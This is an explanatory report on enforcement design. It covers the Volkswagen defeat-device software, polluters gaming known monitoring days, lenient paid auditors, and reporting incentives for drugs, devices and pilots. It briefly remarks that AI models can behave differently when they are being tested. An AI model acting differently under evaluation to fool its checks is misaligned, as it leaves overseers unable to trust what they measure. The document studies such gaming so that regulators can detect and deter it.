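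A new software release can bring back a fault that the company had already fixed, even though software does not gradually return to old habits. The German and Canadian results also suggest that a company may make its fleet drive more safely only temporarily if it expects enforcement to end. Monitoring therefore needs to continue even after a fleet has stopped breaking the rule.

The Houston problem becomes more serious when one company makes the choice for every car. Drivers vary in how they respond to a red-light camera, but a fleet programmed to brake hard at every yellow light would create the same danger at every intersection. The company could also correct the mistake everywhere at once, if someone noticed it. Regulators should therefore look at all of a fleet's crashes, not just the kind the rule was meant to prevent.

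Regression to the mean remains a problem, because a regulator that fines whichever company had the worst month will often see an improvement the next month whether or not the fine had any effect. But a company that can update every car can also update a random half of them, which would give a cleaner comparison than any of these camera studies had. Such a trial would be reasonable when it is uncertain whether an update helps, but not when the update fixes a known fault that endangers children.

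If each half of the fleet drove a million miles a week, and the new software cut violations from 100 to 50, one week would be enough to detect the difference. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, a trial of that size would need nearly nine years to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% drop in injuries.

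## Emissions monitoring and whether firms game what is measured

Drivers who brake for a speed camera and then speed up again lower their measured speed without making the rest of the road safer. A company can similarly reduce its emissions only during a pollution test, and it has more money at stake and engineers to help. How much gaming a regulator should expect depends largely on how it measures emissions.

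Cheating is a third option that the basic deterrence formula leaves out. In the earlier example, a firm faced a $4,000 fine with a 25% chance of detection, so it preferred to spend $700 on a precaution. Now suppose it can spend $100 on fooling the test, which cuts the chance of detection to 5%. Cheating then costs $100 plus an expected fine of $200, much less than the precaution. In general, a firm prefers cheating to complying if

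*k* + *p*<sub>c</sub> × *f* < *c*

where *k* is the cost of cheating, *p*<sub>c</sub> is the chance that the authorities catch a cheat, *f* is the fine and *c* is the cost of complying. To make the precaution cheaper again, the regulator could raise the fine above $12,000. It could also keep the $4,000 fine and add a second test that catches 20% of cheats, since cheating would then cost $900.

The possibility of cheating is a reason to penalize harms instead of violations if violations are easier to hide. With pollution, the harms are usually easier to hide, because few patients can show whose emissions made them ill.

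### A test that the car could recognize

Before a carmaker can sell a model in the United States, the car has to pass a laboratory exhaust test, running on rollers through a sequence of speeds that the government has published. In 2006, Volkswagen began designing a diesel engine for stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides, which are harmful air pollutants. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the project's supervisors realized they could not meet the limits with a car that enough customers would buy. Engineers instead wrote software that recognized the test and ran the emissions controls properly only during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit.

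Volkswagen's software checked whether the car was being tested by tracking steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure, according to a violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. Steering position can reveal a test because a car on rollers can reach highway speed without anyone steering. AI models can also behave differently when they are being tested.

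Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted three diesel cars with portable equipment to measure emissions and drove them on highways, city streets and hills in California. One emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times. But in the standard test at a state laboratory, those two cars emitted about half the limit or less. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies both as Volkswagens.

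A car can emit more on the road than in the laboratory without anyone having cheated. The third car met the limit on most routes but emitted about ten times as much on hilly country roads. A test without hills can miss high emissions from an honestly designed car, so regulators had to find out why the Volkswagens emitted so much on the road.

That took more than 18 months, while Volkswagen employees blamed innocent technical problems. In 2014, the company improved its cheating software. Engineers believed that running in test mode was putting stress on the exhaust system, so they made each car start in road mode and switch only when it recognized a test. They also added a check of the steering wheel's angle. Volkswagen installed the new version in cars that customers already owned and told regulators that the update would fix durability and emissions problems.

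Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. Two earlier settlements, worth $14.7 billion and $1 billion, covered the cars already on the road and the environmental damage. Together these come to $20 billion, or about $34,000 for each of the roughly 590,000 cars. The government did not have to identify anyone the exhaust had made ill. The broadcaster DW reports that a German court sent two former managers to prison and gave two others suspended sentences, and that Volkswagen puts the total cost of the scandal above €30 billion.

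Even a penalty this large may not deter a company that expects to get away with cheating. If Volkswagen's managers had put the chance of detection at 5%, the expected penalty would have been $1 billion of the $20 billion, or about $1,700 per car, which might have been less than the cost of meeting the limits.

The authorities changed the test as well as punishing the company. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that it would screen cars for such software, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The civil settlement required Volkswagen to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed the cheating.

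### Cleaner air on one day in six

Volkswagen used software to recognize emissions tests, but polluters near many American air monitors could know in advance which days the air would be sampled. The monitors check whether each county meets national limits on particulates, which are tiny airborne particles such as soot. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a site cost about $41,000 a year to run with daily readings and $21,000 with readings every sixth day. It let many sites use the cheaper schedule, and it publishes the sampling dates before each year begins.

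*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to measure particulate pollution around monitoring sites. Around 1,193 sites that took readings every sixth day, pollution was 1.6% lower on those days than on the other five. There was no such gap around sites that took readings daily, or around more than 800 sites that mostly followed the six-day schedule but measured pollutants with no legal limit.

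The gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days disappeared when the government retired a monitor. Pollution rose on the days that had been monitored and changed little on the others. Polluters therefore seem to have cut emissions on monitored days without shifting them to the days before and after.

The average gap of 1.6% is small, but the gap was more than 7% when a county's pollution in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit. If the gap stayed at 7% all year, the county's monitor would understate its average pollution by almost 6%. A true level of 15.9 micrograms per cubic meter would appear as 15.0, the limit at the time.

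Local governments may have helped produce the gap. When a county fails the standard, its factories face stricter rules and the area can lose federal money for highways. Zou found that local governments were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue a public pollution warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy. This affected only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so the extra warnings probably explain only a small part of the gap. Large gaps were also more common in areas with many makers of wood products, which often run below full capacity and may find it easier to cut production for a day.

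These penalties depended on air quality rather than on any particular factory's conduct, so they were closer to harm-based sanctions than most pollution rules are. Local officials and polluters still gamed them. Penalizing outcomes does not prevent gaming if the regulator measures those outcomes only on days known in advance.

More frequent monitoring seems to help. Around sites that took readings every third day, the gap was less than 0.3% and could have been due to chance. Moving all roughly 600 six-day sites to daily monitoring would have cost about $12 million a year, on top of the $48 million the whole network already cost.

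### Auditors paid by the factories they audit

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many of the most polluting factories must submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, which gave auditors a reason to be lenient. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the required measurements.

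For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to test a different audit system on 473 plants. They chose about half the plants at random, assigned each a random auditor, and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

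The researchers also ordered back-checks at plants that still chose their own auditors. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious. The table gives the share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

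| Who chose and paid the auditor | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Back-check readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The plant | 73% | 19% |
| The researchers | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution when the plant wasn't paying them. The improvement therefore came from the change in incentives, not from more honest auditors signing up.

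Emissions fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for readings far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. But the threat of punishment alone had clearly not been enough, since the regulator could already strike off auditors who filed false reports, and this had done little good when hardly anyone checked the reports.

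Inspecting more often was much less effective. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) had the Gujarat regulator double its inspection rate at some plants, with the extra visits assigned at random. Compliance rose only slightly. According to an earlier version of the paper, though, these plants were more than twice as likely as others to be cited for breaking a pollution standard. A regulator that judged the policy by the number of citations would therefore have greatly overestimated its success.

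### Automatic monitors that people can switch off

Automation makes it harder for people to invent readings. China automated its air quality stations on different dates in different cities. Changing the equipment doesn't make the air dirtier, so a sudden jump in reported pollution when a city automates suggests that the old readings were too low.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem*, found that reported levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometers across, rose 35% as soon as monitoring was automated, and stayed higher. If the new readings were accurate, the old ones had understated pollution by about a quarter. Reported levels rose in more than 70% of cities, according to the American Economic Association, though the rise was statistically significant in only 33 of them. Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased,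 so the false readings had probably kept some people from protecting themselves.

Automated readings still need an outside check. Zou cites several studies that found discrepancies between satellite data and ground monitors, including a 2018 study of power plants by Karplus, Zhang and Almond.

An accurate monitor still misses pollution if it is off when pollution is high. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether American pollution monitors were more likely to stop working when local governments had forecast high pollution. They began with a monitor in Jersey City that officials were suspected of shutting down on purpose during a traffic jam in 2013. That monitor took 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. The researchers then tested more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters of monitors with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

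### Automatic fines in Surat

Gujarat's regulator later required large coal-burning plants in and around Surat to install continuous monitors on their chimneys. In an initial randomized trial, the monitors had no effect on emissions. Officials could use the readings to decide which plants to visit, but the law allowed penalties based only on samples taken in person.

In *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries* (2025), Greenstone, Pande and colleagues tested what happened when the readings had automatic consequences. The experiment randomly assigned 162 of 318 plants to an emissions market and left the rest under the old rules. A plant in the market needed a permit for every kilogram of particulates it emitted. The regulator limited the number of permits, gave out 80% of them for free and auctioned the rest, and plants could trade them. Each compliance period lasted four to six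 weeks, and at the end a plant owed 200 rupees for each kilogram its permits didn't cover. Permits sold for between 5 and 16 rupees, far less than the fine.

The regulator had to enforce this rule in the first period, when one plant emitted 4,716 kilograms but had permits for only 1,456. It fined the plant 200 rupees for each of the 3,260 kilograms without a permit. The total was 652,000 rupees, more than ten times what the missing permits would have cost. The regulator also closed the plant for two weeks because it had failed to post a required bond.

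Over the whole experiment, plants held enough permits 99% of the time. Before the market opened, only 66% of the same group had met the old pollution standard. These figures measure compliance with different rules, so the better evidence is that plants in the market emitted 20% to 30% less than plants outside it. The market also made a given level of emissions an estimated 11% cheaper to achieve, because plants that could cut pollution cheaply made more of the cuts.

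The trial doesn't isolate the effect of fines, because the regulator also lowered the cap on total emissions from 280 tons a month to 170 once it saw how cheaply plants could comply. But monitors without penalties had achieved nothing, which is strong evidence that the consequences of a bad reading mattered more than the measurement. This also helps explain why extra inspections had done so little. Under the old rules, the regulator could close a plant but did so rarely and unpredictably, and routine violations usually cost little.

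Plants in Surat had to deposit a bond before the market started, 200,000 rupees in most cases, and the regulator took fines out of it. This made it harder for a plant to escape the act-based fine by running out of money.

The market also used a better proxy for harm. The old standard limited the concentration of particulates in the exhaust during a half-hour sample, while the market counted the total mass emitted over several weeks, which is closer to what determines how much pollution people breathe. Chile once ran a particulate market that regulated a much worse proxy, the capacity of each plant's boiler, because it couldn't measure emissions well. Plants got no credit for changing fuel or running filters, so the scheme gave them no reason to use some of the cheapest ways to cut pollution.

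Surat's rules also made it costly to switch off a monitor. Suppose a plant emits 30 kilograms on a normal day and 60 on a dirty one. If the regulator filled gaps in the data with the plant's normal level, the plant could save 30 permits by turning off its monitor on a dirty day. If the regulator assumed 90 kilograms instead, the plant would need 30 more permits than if it had left the monitor on. Surat's regulator used high estimates like this and made them harsher as more data went missing. Plants in the market reported more of their data than plants outside it.

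Assigning high emissions to a plant when its monitor stops can penalize innocent plants, since a power cut can also stop a monitor. After the Covid lockdown, the rule assigned high emissions to plants that had not yet reopened. The regulator accepted their complaints and gave them extra permits. Without those permits, 37 plants would have been in violation.

Gujarat has since extended the Surat market to all the original plants and opened a second one in Ahmedabad, according to *India's first pollution market cuts emissions* (The Week, 2025).

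### Making readings harder to game

Random testing can deter more gaming than a fixed schedule with the same number of tests. Suppose a plant saves $600 a day by turning off a filter, and a reading above the limit brings a $5,000 fine. If the regulator tests every sixth day, the plant can run the filter only on that day and never be fined. If the regulator instead gives each day a one in six chance of a test, the expected fine for a day without the filter is $833, which exceeds the $600 saving, so the plant leaves the filter on. This works only if the plant can't quickly turn the filter on when an inspector arrives.

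Regulators should inspect at random times, but they should often focus on the plants they suspect of polluting most. When Gujarat's regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate that these targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. A regulator also needs to inspect some other plants at random, or it may never discover that its suspicions are out of date.

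Paying auditors from a central fund removes their most obvious reason to please the company, but the company may find another way to reward them. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 paper, examines China's practice of assigning outside firms to run cities' monitoring stations. Air pollution dropped around the time a city signed other contracts with its assigned firm. A rule on independent payment therefore needs to cover all business between the auditor and the company, including later contracts and jobs.

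A second measurement makes false reports riskier, even if it covers only a sample. If a false report is worth 10,000 rupees to an auditor and the regulator re-checks 20% of reports, the penalty has to exceed 50,000 rupees to deter lying. If it re-checks only 2%, the penalty has to exceed 500,000, which a small audit firm might be unable to pay. The second measurement should also differ from the first in ways that help expose cheating. Repeating Volkswagen's laboratory test would have produced the same false result, but measuring emissions on the road showed that they were higher.

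Re-checks are expensive, so a regulator can use patterns in the original readings to decide where to send inspectors. In Gujarat, a large cluster of results just below the limit was a warning sign. Emissions vary too much for most honest plants to hit that range so precisely, even if they aim for it.

Penalties that increase for repeat offenders can stop persistent violations without punishing accidents too harshly. Suppose a plant saves $100 each time it breaks a rule, and the regulator detects a quarter of violations. A $300 fine has an expected cost of only $75, so the plant keeps breaking the rule. If the fine doubles to $600 after a first offense, the expected cost of the next violation is $150 and the plant stops. A plant that broke the rule once by accident pays only $300, but a deliberate violator can profit until its first fine. None of the Indian experiments tested escalation separately.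 In Surat, the fine grew with the size of the violation and was high from the start.

Deception also needs a higher penalty than the violation it conceals. In the example at the start of this section, a fine of more than $12,000 would stop the cheating, but charging every violator that much would greatly overpunish those that hid nothing. The regulator could keep the ordinary fine at $4,000 and charge more than $12,000 only when it catches a firm rigging the test. Firms would then have less reason to hide violations, and the regulator's readings would be more reliable.

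## Drug safety reporting and whether penalties suppress reports

A drug regulator can't monitor every patient, so it mostly depends on other people to report when a drug has harmed someone. Pharmacovigilance is the collection and analysis of reports of suspected side effects after a drug goes on sale. Trials before approval often include only a few thousand people, so they can easily miss a reaction that affects one patient in 10,000. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* notes that many warnings about medicines still begin when one clinician decides that an event might be worth reporting.

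US law penalizes drug companies for failing to report side effects, not for the number they report. A company that learns of a serious side effect missing from the drug's label has 15 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), even if no one has shown that the drug caused it. A company that breaks the reporting rules may face enforcement, according to FDA's *Postmarketing Adverse Event Reporting Compliance Program*. Fining companies for each report would give them a reason to stop asking doctors about side effects.

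### Why a high count can be a good sign

Most side effects are never reported to regulators. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the side effects found through intensive searches with those reported to regulators. In the median study, 94% of side effects had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

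Doctors don't reliably report even severe reactions. In five of the hospital studies, a median of 95% of serious reactions went unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin peels away. Canada's monitoring program had received reports of only 4% of them, or about 27.

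These figures are not evidence that companies hide side effects, because reporting is voluntary for American doctors and a company can't pass on a reaction nobody has told it about. But a company can raise the reporting rate by training its sales staff, following up complaints and making it easy for doctors to call.

Suppose two companies sell equally safe drugs, each of which causes 10,000 reactions a year. The careless company reports 6% of them and the diligent one 30%. The table shows what would happen if a regulator charged $1,000 per report, both before and after the diligent company made its drug twice as safe.

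| Company | Actual reactions | Share reported | Reports | Total charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 10,000 | 6% | 600 | $600,000 |
| Diligent | 10,000 | 30% | 3,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Diligent, with a safer drug | 5,000 | 30% | 1,500 | $1,500,000 |

The diligent company has five times as many reports as the careless one, with no difference in safety. Even after halving its adverse reactions, it still pays two and a half times as much.

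A higher reporting rate may protect patients better. If a regulator investigates a rare reaction after three reports, about 50 patients will have suffered the reaction by then at a 6% reporting rate, but only about 10 at a 30% rate.

Trends are just as hard to interpret. In Ghana, reports rose from 13 to 126 per million people between 2012 and 2018 (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, 2023, *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*). Better reporting is a much more likely explanation than medicines becoming ten times as dangerous. The FDA received 780,000 reports in 2011 and more than 2.3 million in 2021 (Fronteras Desk, *Study raises concerns about FDA evidence and transparency*), but the totals alone don't separate the effects of more drug use, more reporting and more harm.

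A regulator could correct a company's count by measuring its reporting rate in a sample of patients. If one company reports 600 reactions at a rate of 6% and another reports 3,000 at a rate of 30%, the corrected count for each is 10,000. But one correction won't work for every kind of harm. *Comparison of hospital episodes with 'drug-induced' disorders* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) compared British reports of 20 types of reaction with hospital admissions for the same conditions. Some types had no reports, while others had up to 30% more reports than recorded admissions.

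### Reports that follow publicity

News about a side effect can increase reports of it, because doctors start looking for it and patients remember symptoms they had ignored. Researchers call this stimulated reporting. A regulator that sees a surge in reports after a warning may wrongly conclude that the drug has become more dangerous.

Disproportionality analysis reduces this problem by looking at the mix of reports instead of the total. A common version, the proportional reporting ratio, compares a reaction's share of the reports about one drug with its share of the reports about all other drugs:

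ratio = (*a* / *n*) / (*c* / *m*)

Here *a* of the *n* reports about the drug mention the reaction, as do *c* of the *m* reports about all other drugs. Suppose 50 of a drug's 1,000 reports mention liver injury, compared with 1,000 of the 100,000 reports about other drugs. The shares are 5% and 1%, so the ratio is 5 and the regulator has a reason to investigate.

If the company reports every side effect five times as often, it will have 250 liver reports out of 5,000. The share is still 5%, so the ratio doesn't change. The ratio also stays the same if publicity makes doctors report all of a drug's side effects more often.

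The ratio is less reliable when one reaction gets publicity. If a news story about liver injury triples the liver reports to 150 and changes nothing else, the total rises to 1,100 and the ratio jumps to 13.6. Every other reaction also becomes a smaller share of the total, which could hide a second problem. Analysts can look separately at reports from before the story, or check hospital records, which don't depend on anyone deciding to file a report. The FDA's Sentinel Initiative takes the second approach, searching insurance claims and health records for possible harms.

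The ratio is a way to choose what to investigate, but it is a poor basis for a fine, because a drug that caused five times as many reactions of every kind would still have ordinary ratios.

Complaints about driverless cars could have the same bias. After news that Waymo's cars were passing school buses, parents may have started reporting passes they would once have ignored, so more complaints after the recall would be weak evidence that the fix had failed. Footage from Austin's bus cameras is better evidence because the cameras record passes regardless of news coverage.

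### How a fine can stop a company from looking

A company that must report its own violations will compare the cost of reporting with the cost of staying silent. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proposed a way to make reporting cheaper without giving up deterrence. The state charges a party that reports itself slightly less than it would expect to pay by staying silent. If the ordinary fine is *f* and the detection probability is *p*, the fine for a reported violation should be just under *p* × *f*.

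In an earlier example, a developer's cars had broken a rule 1,000 times, and each violation had a 10% chance of being detected and fined $300. If the developer stays silent, it pays an average of $30 per violation. If the fine for a reported violation is $29, the developer saves $1,000 on average by reporting all of them, and it still has almost as much reason to avoid violations as before. The regulator learns of all 1,000 violations instead of about 100, and doesn't have to search for them.

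Waiving the fine entirely would also produce reports, but a developer could then break the rule, report itself and pay nothing. The smaller fine prevents this, but the regulator must know roughly how likely detection is. If the true chance were 5%, a developer that stayed silent would expect to pay only $15, so it would not report itself and pay $29.

Kaplow and Shavell's solution works for parties that already know what they did. A large company often has to search its own records to find out, and the prospect of a fine can discourage it from looking. Jennifer Arlen analyzed this problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). When a company is liable for its employees' crimes, monitoring them prevents some crimes but makes the authorities more likely to discover the others. If the greater risk of discovery raises the company's expected fines by more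 than prevention lowers them, a higher fine makes the company monitor less.

Suppose a company that doesn't monitor has 100 violations a year. The authorities find 10 of them and fine the company $10,000 for each, for a total of $100,000. Monitoring would cost $20,000 and prevent 40 violations, but it would leave records that let the authorities find half of the remaining 60. The company would then pay $300,000 in fines plus the cost of monitoring, so it has a financial reason not to monitor. Doubling the fine strengthens that reason, because monitoring would then raise the company's costs by $420,000 instead of $220,000.

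A lower fine for violations that the company finds and reports can solve the problem. If the company finds and reports all 60 violations and pays $1,000 for each, its total cost is $80,000 including monitoring, less than the $100,000 it pays if it doesn't look. The regulator could also penalize failure to monitor, as drug safety law does when it requires companies to have a system for handling reports.

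Harm-based sanctions can discourage monitoring too, if victims need the company's records to prove what happened. The effect should be weaker for driverless car crashes than for drug side effects that look like ordinary illnesses, because a person injured in a crash already knows whose car it was.

### Companies that reported late or not at all

This system works only if companies expect a penalty for failing to report. In 2012, British inspectors made a routine visit to the drug company Roche to check how it handled safety reports. Roche identified about 80,000 reports that it had never evaluated for suspected side effects. They came from an American program that helped patients get its medicines. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) reported that they included 15,161 deaths. The program recorded every death regardless of cause, so nobody knew how many of those patients had died of their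 disease. The inspectors also found problems with how Roche had handled about 23,000 other suspected reactions and 600 reports from clinical trials.

That October, the EMA opened an inquiry covering 19 medicines. It was the first case under a regulation that allows fines of up to 5% of a company's EU turnover, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *Roche Avoids Sanctions under EU Penalties Regulation* (2017). Prescrire, a French drug bulletin, put the amount at stake at nearly $700 million. The EMA finished its first report in 2014, but the European Commission sent the case back a year later for more fact-finding, according to the EMA's *European Commission closes infringement procedure against Roche*. The Commission closed the case without penalty in December 2017, more than five years after it began, according to the European Commission's *Pharma investigations* (2017).

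The Commission was satisfied because Roche had accepted the findings, fixed its system and promised to maintain it. The European Medicines Agency also announced in 2016, in *Infringement procedure against Roche*, that it had found no important new safety concerns in the late data and that patients should keep taking the medicines as advised.

The law firm Van Bael & Bellis welcomed the outcome as a sign that the Commission uses the regulation to improve compliance and not as an end in itself. Prescrire thought the leniency was inconsistent with how the law treats ordinary people. The outcome is close to the learning approach described earlier, in which a developer that fixes its mistakes is not punished. The weakness of this outcome is that Roche fixed its mistakes only after an inspection. Suppose evaluating 80,000 reports costs $100 each, or $8 million in total. If a company has a 25% chance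 of an inspection that finds the backlog, and the only consequence is having to do the work, the expected cost of waiting is $2 million. Roche also faced the expense of a five-year investigation and some bad publicity, which may deter other companies more than this example suggests.

Medical device makers in the United States often report late. They normally have 30 days to tell the FDA about a death, serious injury or malfunction. Alexander Everhart of Washington University and colleagues examined 4.4 million reports that manufacturers filed between September 2019 and December 2022. According to BMJ Group's press release *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, 71% were on time, 4.5% arrived between 31 and 180 days after the manufacturer learned of the event, and 9.1% arrived later still. About 600,000 reports were therefore known to be late.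 The press release's opening figure of more than 1.2 million late reports also includes those with missing or invalid dates.

Manufacturers reported 1,004 deaths late, or 7% of the deaths in the data, compared with 13% of injuries and 14% of malfunctions. Among reports with usable dates, late reports were more common for the riskiest class of device (22.4%) than for the safest (6.9%).

Three companies filed 54.8% of the late reports, according to *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025). Becton Dickinson (BD) filed 25.2%, or about 151,000. A BD spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the reports came from a review of 2 million old service records, which followed an inspection in March 2020, and that the company had not held back customers' complaints. If so, BD's total is high partly because it searched its old records. Under a fine of $1,000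 per late report, BD would have paid $151 million for what it found, while a company that left its old records unread would have paid nothing, which is the problem Arlen described.

BD's account doesn't fully excuse the company, since it could have checked those records earlier. Other delays look more suspicious. For one glucose monitor, every late report arrived in the month its manufacturer recalled the device. The manufacturer might have been withholding the reports, or the recall might have led it to search its files. Everhart and colleagues could not determine why manufacturers reported late or whether the delays had harmed patients.

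They recommended that the FDA send warning letters, follow them with stronger enforcement and perhaps publish a list of the companies with the most late reports. Any penalty for lateness would also need to cover missing dates, because manufacturers supply the date they learned of an event, and a company that expected a fine could leave it blank or enter a later one. The fine should also be lower for old reports that a company finds itself than for those that inspectors find.

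Drug companies have faced little risk of punishment for reporting late either. Psychiatric News' *1 in 10 Serious or Unexpected Adverse Drug Events Not Reported* quotes a comment that the FDA had taken no disciplinary action against companies that missed its deadlines. Pinar Karaca-Mandic, one of the researchers, cautioned that it was hard to judge whether tougher action would work without knowing the cost of enforcement.

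Fines are just as rare for companies and researchers who don't report clinical trial results. They normally have a year after a trial to submit results to a public registry, and the maximum penalty is $10,000 a day, according to Clinical Leader's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026). A year's delay could cost $3.65 million. Yet the FDA estimated in 2026 that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be subject to this requirement had no results in the registry.

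On 30 March 2026, the FDA sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials. By late April, it had sent only 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021 (Wicks and Clissold, 2026, *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*). In July, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement list showed no fines for those eight formal notices. The agency had earlier refused a petition to impose fines but agreed to publish its preliminary notices (Citeline, *Clinical Trial Reporting*). It sent two more noncompliance letters in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

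FDA Commissioner Marty Makary accused companies of suppressing unfavorable results. The lawyers Wicks and Clissold think most failures to report have more ordinary causes, such as missed deadlines, staff turnover or a sponsor that no longer exists. A credible fine could help with the first two, because a company that expected to pay would put someone in charge of the deadline, but it can't affect a company that has closed.

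Regulators so rarely impose these fines that drug and device reporting provides little evidence about whether heavy fines would make companies report more or search less for safety problems. The evidence does show that when a legal duty to report has little enforcement, many reports are late or missing.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

Aviation regulators have tried protected reporting, which spares people some or all of the penalty for mistakes they promptly report. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started such a program in 1975. It soon had NASA collect the reports instead, because it thought people would report more if the reports didn't go to the regulator. Pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and others can file reports. NASA removes the names and returns the part of the form that identifies the sender, who keeps it as proof of filing.

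The FAA doesn't use these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. It may still learn of the violation some other way, for example from radar. According to FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a pilot who has filed a report will then escape a fine or license suspension if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
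- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years; and
- the pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The FAA can still formally find that the pilot broke a rule. That finding removes the pilot's protection for the next five years, so pilots can't rely on the waiver to excuse repeated mistakes. Only a finding removes protection, so a pilot can file any number of reports without losing it.

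The policy is partly harm-based because it excludes accidents. If two pilots made the same mistake on a runway and one hit another plane, only the pilot who hit nothing could escape a penalty by reporting it. The distinction is practical, because investigators will examine an accident anyway but may never hear of a near miss unless the pilot tells them. NASA asks people not to send it reports of accidents or crimes, and if it receives any, it passes them on with the sender's name attached.

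These terms suit individual pilots better than they would an AI developer. A company with thousands of cars could lose protection for its whole fleet because of one violation in five years. A regulator could instead withdraw protection only for the same fault, or only if the company had failed to fix it. The 10-day limit would be easier to apply to AI developers. It starts when a person should have known about the violation, so a company couldn't extend the deadline by not checking its own logs.

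Denmark's experience suggests that confidentiality can affect reporting as much as fines do. In 1997, a freedom of information request forced the country's aviation authority to reveal the contents of incident reports. Airlines and other operators objected, and in 1998 the authority received half as many reports as in 1996, according to a presentation by Denmark's Civil Aviation Administration (2007). The accident investigation bureau also stopped giving the authority extra information.

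In 2001, the Danish parliament voted unanimously to make flight safety reporting mandatory and to guarantee reporters confidentiality and immunity from punishment. Anyone who breaches that confidentiality commits an offense, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*.

The fall in reports is more direct evidence of suppression than anything in the drug cases, though it comes from one small country and compares only two years. The fall followed the disclosure of reports, not an increase in fines. An AI developer that could avoid a fine by reporting an incident might still keep quiet if journalists or victims' lawyers could read the report. But secrecy would defeat the purpose of a registry of trial results, which doctors need to read, and it could prevent an injured person from learning that the company already knew about the danger.

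### From more reports to fewer accidents

A report prevents an accident only if someone reads it, finds the cause and fixes it. According to a Danish paper for ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, reports under Denmark's new law revealed many situations that could have put a plane or vehicle on a runway when it shouldn't have been there. The authority and the companies that run air traffic services then took action. The paper does not show how many collisions this prevented.

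Not every gain in aviation safety since 1975 can be credited to protected reporting. According to FlightGlobal, an independent study for Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, found that air traffic safety had improved in every respect except incident reporting and data sharing. Eurocontrol blamed those two exceptions on the lack of legal protection, in most European countries, for people who reported incidents. The improvement was partly in compliance with safety requirements, which does not necessarily mean fewer crashes.

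The number of drug safety reports also doesn't show how much harm they prevent. The EMA's review of Roche's late data did not change the approved uses of its medicines or the advice to patients, so those reports would probably have made little difference if they had arrived on time. Other late reports may matter much more. Philips recalled more than 15 million breathing machines in 2021 because foam inside them was breaking down, and journalists found that the company had received thousands of reports before notifying the FDA. Earlier reports could have led to an earlier recall, but the number of reports doesn't show how many injuries that would have prevented.

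Aviation accidents in one country are too rare to settle the question. Danish airspace had about 550,000 instrument-guided flights a year around the time of the reform. If one flight in a million ended in a fatal accident, Denmark would average about 5.5 such accidents a decade. A law that halved the risk would reduce that to about 2.8, but a drop that small could easily be due to chance.

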